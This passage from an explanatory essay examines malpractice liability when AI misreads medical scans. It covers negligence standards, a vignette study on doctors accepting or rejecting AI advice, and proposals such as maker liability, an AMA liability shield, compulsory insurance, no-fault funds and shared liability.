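The patient can claim that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed without AI. If the bleed was too faint for that, he has to argue that not using the AI was negligent. An American court would usually ask what other specialists do, so he would probably lose if few hospitals used such software and might win if nearly all did. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the standard of care may come to include AI, and Mello and Guha think courts could eventually see not adopting it as harmful.

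Following common practice has not always protected doctors from liability. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although specialists did not routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and the disease could blind her. Few courts have followed that decision, but a patient could make the same argument about an AI that the hospital already owned and had switched off.

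He must also show that the AI would have found his bleed. This may be easier than proving what another doctor would have seen, because an expert can run the stored scan through the software. The expert must use the version the hospital had at the time, since a later one may be better. NHS Resolution advises health organisations to record which version of each tool was in use, which would help identify the right one.

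#### The AI read the scan alone

With no radiologist to sue, the patient could seek compensation from the hospital or the AI's maker. The hospital could be negligent if it had used the AI for a kind of scan it was not designed for, ignored earlier misses or failed to monitor its performance. In America, the patient might have no claim against a hospital that had chosen a well-tested system and monitored it carefully. He would then be compensated only if he could prove a design defect.

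The law is also unclear about what to compare the AI with. A court could compare it with a competent radiologist, the best rival software or the accuracy its maker promised. An AI might miss half as many bleeds as radiologists do but still miss one that almost any radiologist would have seen. In a negligence case, a court would normally consider that individual scan rather than the AI's overall miss rate, since a radiologist with an excellent record is still liable for a careless reading.

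### Why liability favours deference and paper review

A radiologist who worries about being sued has a reason to accept an AI's flag even when she thinks it is wrong. If she dismisses a correct flag, she may have to explain that to a jury, whereas following a wrong one usually leads to more tests for the patient and no lawsuit. Bernstein fears this will lead to defensive medicine, meaning tests that protect the doctor more than the patient, like the follow-ups that two of Kim's radiologists described.

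Deferring can harm patients. Suppose that 20 of the 95 people with false flags in the example above have a clot that the drug could dissolve. If the radiologist accepts every flag, she catches the two bleeds she would have dismissed, but 20 patients may go without a drug that could have saved part of their brain. A second radiologist could correct many of these mistakes, but stroke patients lose more brain tissue with every minute of delay. Harm from missed treatment is also harder to prove than harm from a drug, so liability does little to discourage it.

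The pressure to defer may depend on whether the AI recommends something unusual. Tacconelli and colleagues gave 2,808 people a case in which a cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

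| | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted non-standard dose | Rejected non-standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged the doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues. Scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, and these results suggest that it may not. But only 248 German doctors took part, and the researchers counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, so a moderate difference could remain. Flagging a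 visible bleed is also closer to standard advice than to an unusual treatment, so the results give a radiologist little reason to expect leniency for overruling a flag.

If makers face more liability when their AI acts alone, they have an incentive to sell the same software as an adviser and state in the licence that a doctor makes the final decision. They have little reason to check whether the doctor has time to make that decision. If she reviews a hundred scans an hour, the hospital may save nearly as much money as it would under full automation, while she takes most of the legal risk. The liability rule can therefore lead to nominal review, with the doctor blamed for an outcome she hardly controlled.

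The EU directive weakens this incentive, because a licence cannot exclude the maker's liability to the patient. The incentive remains, however, because a maker whose instructions require a careful human reading can still argue that the product was safe when used as instructed and that only the radiologist was at fault.

### Proposals for sharing the risk

#### Makers who accept liability

The maker of the retinal test IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for its system's errors. This puts the cost on the company that can improve the software, and a clinic without an eye specialist can use the test with less fear of being sued. In Utah, too, companies whose AI renews prescriptions must cover the harm it causes. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this may influence how courts and regulators later assign responsibility.

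Accepting liability for riskier tasks could be expensive. Suppose an AI reads 100,000 head scans alone, 5,000 of them with a bleed, and misses 2% of the bleeds. If 20 of the 100 missed patients suffer serious harm that a correct reading would have prevented, and each receives $1 million, the company must charge $200 a scan to cover the payments. Halving the misses would save it $100 a scan, which is a strong reason to improve the software. But a company that can't afford the payments will either stay out of the market or add a doctor in name only.

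A company's promise to a clinic may also be worth little to the patient. It may not cover a poor image or a use outside the instructions, and a small company may no longer exist by the time the patient sues. Voluntary promises appeal most to companies with good products, so the riskiest products are the least likely to be covered.

#### A shield for doctors

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA wants to hold makers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA points out that a doctor may have no way of knowing that an AI's recommendation is based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete test results.

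This argument is reasonable where the doctor could not have caught the error, but the words "as intended" cause problems in other cases. If the instructions require the radiologist to examine every scan herself and she merely agrees with the AI, she has not used it as intended, and the shield would not protect her. Protecting her anyway would remove a reason for her to look carefully. The patient could also be worse off, since he would lose his claim against the doctor while his claim against the maker remained as difficult as before. A legislature that adopted the AMA's shield would need to make product claims easier at the same time.

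The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit from the liability shield, but some evidence supports its complaint about blame. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

#### Compulsory insurance

The AMA also wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. This would protect patients who win claims against companies with little money, but it would not help them prove their claims. Insurers would have to set prices with very little experience of such claims. Unlike one doctor's mistakes, which affect her own patients, a bad software update could cause the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals in one week. An insurer that covered all of them could face hundreds of claims at once, so it might charge a lot, cap its payments or refuse to cover autonomous systems.

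#### No-fault funds

Under a no-fault scheme, the patient applies to a fund without having to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand and the Nordic countries already compensate many medical injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for vaccine injuries. A similar fund for AI could collect a small charge on every scan. The patient with the bleed would not need to find out whether the radiologist, the hospital or the software was most to blame, which is a great advantage when it is hard to tell how the AI works.

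The fund would still have to decide which injuries qualify. A vaccine injury is a new harm to a healthy person, but the man with the missed bleed was already ill, so somebody must estimate how he would have done with a correct diagnosis. If the fund covered only AI errors, a patient would get compensation more easily for a bleed missed by software than for the same bleed missed by a doctor. A flat charge would also make careful companies pay for the errors of careless ones. The fund could charge each company according to its record, but it would then have to work out which errors were the company's fault.

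#### Shared liability

*Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a 2026 AMA framework also divides responsibility, among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework targets contract clauses that make the buyer cover the vendor's losses.

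Hospitals can already negotiate such a division of liability. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the AI's output and hospitals for poor installation or misuse. They thought in 2024 that hospitals had the bargaining power to insist on these terms, because many developers were competing for their business. An individual doctor who subscribes to an AI service has much less power. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) criticises terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence.

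Dividing liability can leave the patient without full compensation. Suppose a court awards him $2 million and finds the radiologist 50% responsible, the system's maker 40% and the hospital 10%. If each pays only its own share and the maker is bankrupt, he loses $800,000. If he can collect the full amount from any of them, he can still get the $2 million, but the hospital may have to pay all of it despite being only 10% responsible. Lawyers for all three would also spend a long time arguing about the percentages. The patient could be paid sooner if the hospital had to compensate him first and then recover the other shares from the radiologist and the maker.
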